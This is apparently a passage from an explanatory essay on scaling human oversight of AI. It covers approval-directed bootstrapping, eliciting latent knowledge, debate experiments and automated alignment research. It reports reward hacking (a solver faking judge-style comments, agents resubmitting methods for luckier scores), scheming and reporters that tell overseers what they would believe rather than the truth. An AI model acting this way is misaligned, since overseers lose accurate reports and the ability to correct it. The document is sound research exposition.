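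LMCA may also give models a clearer standard to match. Its rubric specifies in detail what each rating means, and one person applied it to nearly every critique. TASTE's labels come from six researchers who sometimes weighted importance and novelty differently. A model that follows instructions well would score higher on LMCA than on TASTE even if its judgment is no better about arguments than about research.

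Finally, the answers may be in the models' training data. The LMCA researchers adapted 168 of the position texts from books and another 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and philosophers may have published replies to many of the same arguments. A model could recognise a standard objection and recall how philosophers received it, but it could not do this for a newly written research proposal. A rising LMCA score would then partly measure how well models remember philosophers' verdicts, including any mistaken ones.

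Some of these explanations are easy to test. Researchers could recalculate the LMCA scores using only critiques rated above 0.5, to see whether models can rank good critiques. They could also compare scores on well-known positions with scores on arguments written after the models' training data ends. If the best models still did well on strong critiques of new arguments, and philosophers from outside the team agreed with the ratings, the models' scores would be much harder to explain by recall, style or one rater's habits.

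## Plans to build better judgment from human approval step by step

In the benchmarks described so far, the human judges stay the same while the models improve. A more ambitious plan would improve the judges too, by having each model help people judge the next one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both rely on some version of this idea in their plans for making highly capable AI systems safe.

### Approval-directed bootstrapping

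Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. It works best if the overseer has very good judgment, so Christiano looked for a way to get an overseer with better judgment than an unaided person.

His answer was that someone who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly more capable than they are. That agent can then help the person oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. In practice this can be one continuous process in which the agent predicts how the person would rate each possible action. Occasionally developers ask the person, who may consult the agent before answering, and train the agent on the verdict. The agent is little help at first, but as it learns, the person's verdicts become better informed.

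Suppose the agents write research reports and the person has a day to check each one:

1. In round one, the person and some human helpers check reports by Agent 1. Developers train Agent 1 on the verdicts, and it learns to predict in seconds a verdict that took people a day.
2. In round two, the person checks reports by Agent 2 and can ask many copies of Agent 1 to examine different parts. Each part now gets as much attention as a whole report did before. Developers train Agent 2 on these better-informed verdicts, and Agent 2 helps to judge Agent 3.

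Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of reports contains 100 flaws. Ninety are ordinary, and the person and helpers miss 30% of these at random. The other ten come from a misconception that the person and helpers all share, such as overestimating how many results from small experiments will hold up. Each agent learns to judge as well as the team that trained it, and an ordinary flaw goes unnoticed only if both the person and the agent miss it.

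| Who checks the reports | Ordinary flaws missed | Flaws missed because of the misconception | Misconception's share of missed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and human helpers | 27 | 10 | 27% |
| Person with Agent 1 | 8 | 10 | 55% |
| Person with Agent 2 | 2 | 10 | 80% |

The process corrects oversights well but does not correct the misconception. If the person asks Agent 1 whether a small experiment is convincing, it gives the answer it learned from the person, which may look like independent confirmation. An experiment could expose the misconception, and so could longer thought if a helper noticed that the misconception conflicted with something else the person believed. Until the misconception is exposed, an agent that objected to small experiments would lose approval.

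The plan also depends on several assumptions:

- A person with the current agent's help can reliably judge the next agent.
- Training passes on the person's judgment, including to cases that nobody rated.
- The agent tells the person what it has found, even if the person would prefer to hear something else.
- Mistakes don't build up. If each of ten rounds had an independent 5% chance of adding a serious mistake that later rounds missed, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 60%.

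### What a model inherits from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what training passes on from a grader to a model. In 814 runs, they trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know". Some graders had the answer key, while others were language models without one.

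Even when the graders knew the answers, little of that knowledge carried over to new questions, where it accounted for only about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

Errors about a whole category did carry over. Of the 750 training questions, one of the models correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known. In a separate test, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted them all and 90% when it rejected them all.

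The trained model also refused many answers that its own judge would have accepted, so the error grew in a single round. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The usual measures, overall accuracy and the share of questions refused, did not reveal the loss.

These were small models answering trivia, and no model went on to judge a successor. But the result is a reason not to assume that later rounds will dilute an error that judges share. The researchers could find this error because they knew the capitals, but on a fuzzy task they might not know which category to check.

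When the researchers prevented the model from answering "I don't know", it got 94% of the capitals it had refused to name right. A model's answers after approval training can therefore leave out information it could give, which is a problem for any plan that relies on the model as an adviser.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what a person would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief will swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the predictor has to represent the swap somehow to forecast the picture correctly. Developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

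People can reliably train the reporter only on situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do perfectly on those. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe.

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
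|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm scares the thief away | Diamond is there | There | There |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief tapes over the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief leaves a convincing fake | Diamond is there | Gone | There |

In the first three situations, what a person would believe is also true. Both reporters match every label, so they have the same training loss, and both would score 100% on a test made of such questions. The reporters differ only when the thief leaves a fake, and people can't label that case correctly. If people labelled it anyway, they would say the diamond was there, and the direct translator would be marked wrong for saying it was gone. With 10 such mistakes in 1,000 labels, the direct translator would score 99% and the human simulator 100%.

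Bootstrapping is meant to increase the number of situations people can check. Christiano and colleagues consider a simple version, in which one person secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses. The person exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the answer wrong, so training will discourage it. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, will get it right.

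The same thing can happen when AI assistants help people understand more. The reporter could simulate what a person with the best available help would believe. It would still fail to report tampering that relied on facts even this person didn't understand, and the training data would contain no examples of such tampering.

This argument shows only that the method could fail. Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, and they say it is not obvious which reporter would result from training. The direct translator might be easier to learn, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students often improved on their teachers' labels, but they gained almost nothing when they could simply repeat those labels.

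Developers could also reward a property they expect only honest reporters to have. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict. A human simulator could get this reward too, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that fit the video.

### Automating alignment research

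Bowkis and colleagues consider a bootstrapping plan to automate alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Agent N and human researchers study how to make Agent N+1 safe, and then Agent N+1 helps do the same for its successor. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The capability gap between one agent and the next should be small enough for the current agent to do the necessary research.

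Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go wrong even if the first agent is not scheming, because the assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. One such task is interpreting indirect evidence. Developers can't safely test an agent by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on evidence such as artificial tests and experiments on weaker models.

Another such task is combining studies that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study would certainly give a reassuring result if the agent were safe, and would give one half the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, they would all be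 reassuring even if the agent were scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, and more studies with the same assumption would hardly lower it.

If people misjudge such evidence, training an agent on their approval teaches it to write assessments that persuade them, whether or not the assessments are correct. Science usually recovers from misjudgments because later results expose them, but here that might happen only after a dangerous agent is already in use.

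Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors would be harder to find:

- As explained earlier, training on approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested for scheming.
- Agents may use arguments that people cannot follow.
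- Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make related mistakes.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can review carefully.

They do not estimate how often these errors would occur. The five judges doubted the same correct answers, which is some evidence that models make related mistakes, though those judges were much smaller models than a research agent would be. The large volume of research could also help if people had agents repeat important experiments using different methods.

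### Two ways to avoid relying on direct approval

Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives to training directly on people's approval of hard fuzzy tasks. One is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing tests of honesty, then use that knowledge to design a better test. But if people can't tell a good new test from a bad one, they can't check whether the skill has carried over. And if the existing tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results may teach the agent something other than how to measure it.

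They suggest either developing a theory that predicts when skills carry over or getting better at judging the hard task directly, which is the aim of scalable oversight. Many scalable oversight methods divide a hard question into easier ones, let people judge those, and combine the answers.

This leaves two problems. The first is that some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgment, such as how much an experiment on a specially trained model reveals about a different model. Bowkis and colleagues accept that the method is useful if people judge the parts better than the whole, but say nobody knows how far this holds for alignment research. The second is combining the answers, because existing methods don't properly account for connections between uncertain judgments. In the example of the ten studies, people could judge each study correctly and still reach a final probability of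 0.1% instead of 9%.

### Debates with human judges

Defenders of bootstrapping reply that AI systems could speed up safety research as much as they speed up the development of more capable models. Defenders need assisted judges to improve quickly enough to assess each new agent, but they don't need the method to be perfect. Researchers can test whether assistance makes judges more accurate by using questions with known answers that are hidden from the judges.

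The best-known form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, proposed it with Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. They hoped false claims would be harder to defend than true ones when an opponent could point out the flaws.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which could be true or false, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

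Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs. But the debate group started about 10 points lower, so it finished only 9 points ahead of the other group, and its final accuracy was not far above guessing. In a version that combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser.

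Persuasive tricks can still sway judges in a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. These tactics, used equally often for and against the real culprit, moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

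This may overstate the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and they left the other side's speeches unchanged, so that side could not point out the trick. In a real debate, the other side could tell the judge that an argument was a fallacy. But the manipulated speeches came from a model following written instructions, and a model trained to win debates might find more effective tactics.

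### When a critic helps an AI judge

If AI models also act as judges, developers can run far more debates, but the results are less consistent. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether its answer was right. The researchers scored each judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and wrong answers. Adding a critic that commented on the answer raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and hardly changed it for the other two.

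The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers, which is the error that approval training exploits. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Developers also need some questions with known answers to confirm that a critic is better than the judge.

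*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model as well as to judge it. A Gemini model solved maths problems, and a weaker one judged the solutions without the answer key. In ordinary training, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution.

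Ordinary training led to over-optimisation, with the judge's approval rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, accuracy peaked slightly higher and then stayed close to that peak.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
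| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think training will produce debaters who exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could confirm that the limit worked on maths problems by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key, but on a fuzzy task they would have to find the right restrictions without this check. They also expect judges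 to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones when the question has no clear answer.

### Automated researchers with measurable goals

The agents that fixed ten kinds of misbehaviour in August 2026 are the closest thing so far to working automated alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one problem at a time, such as deception, flattery or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on small models and receiving scores on three to five benchmarks.

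The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, its ordinary average would be 60% but its geometric mean would be zero. For all ten problems, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had hidden from the agents.

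For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitoring also showed that 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score.

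One experiment came close to a round of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable but had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, and the same kind of audit had guided the search, so the score probably overstates the improvement.

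These results don't contradict the argument made by Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks, not people's opinions of the research, determine whether a fix works. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the benchmarks are only indirect measures of how a model will behave in use. The agents also cannot work this way on a problem that nobody has discovered or learned to measure. Somebody still has to decide whether good results on these ten problems mean a model is safe, which is one of the fuzzy judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

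Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to test methods for improving such judgments. The first gives non-experts AI assistance on questions whose answers experts can grade. This would show whether the method corrects non-experts' mistakes, but not whether it corrects mistakes that experts share. The second uses finished research projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ended. If experts had expected a different result, researchers could check whether judges with AI assistance would have predicted the right one.
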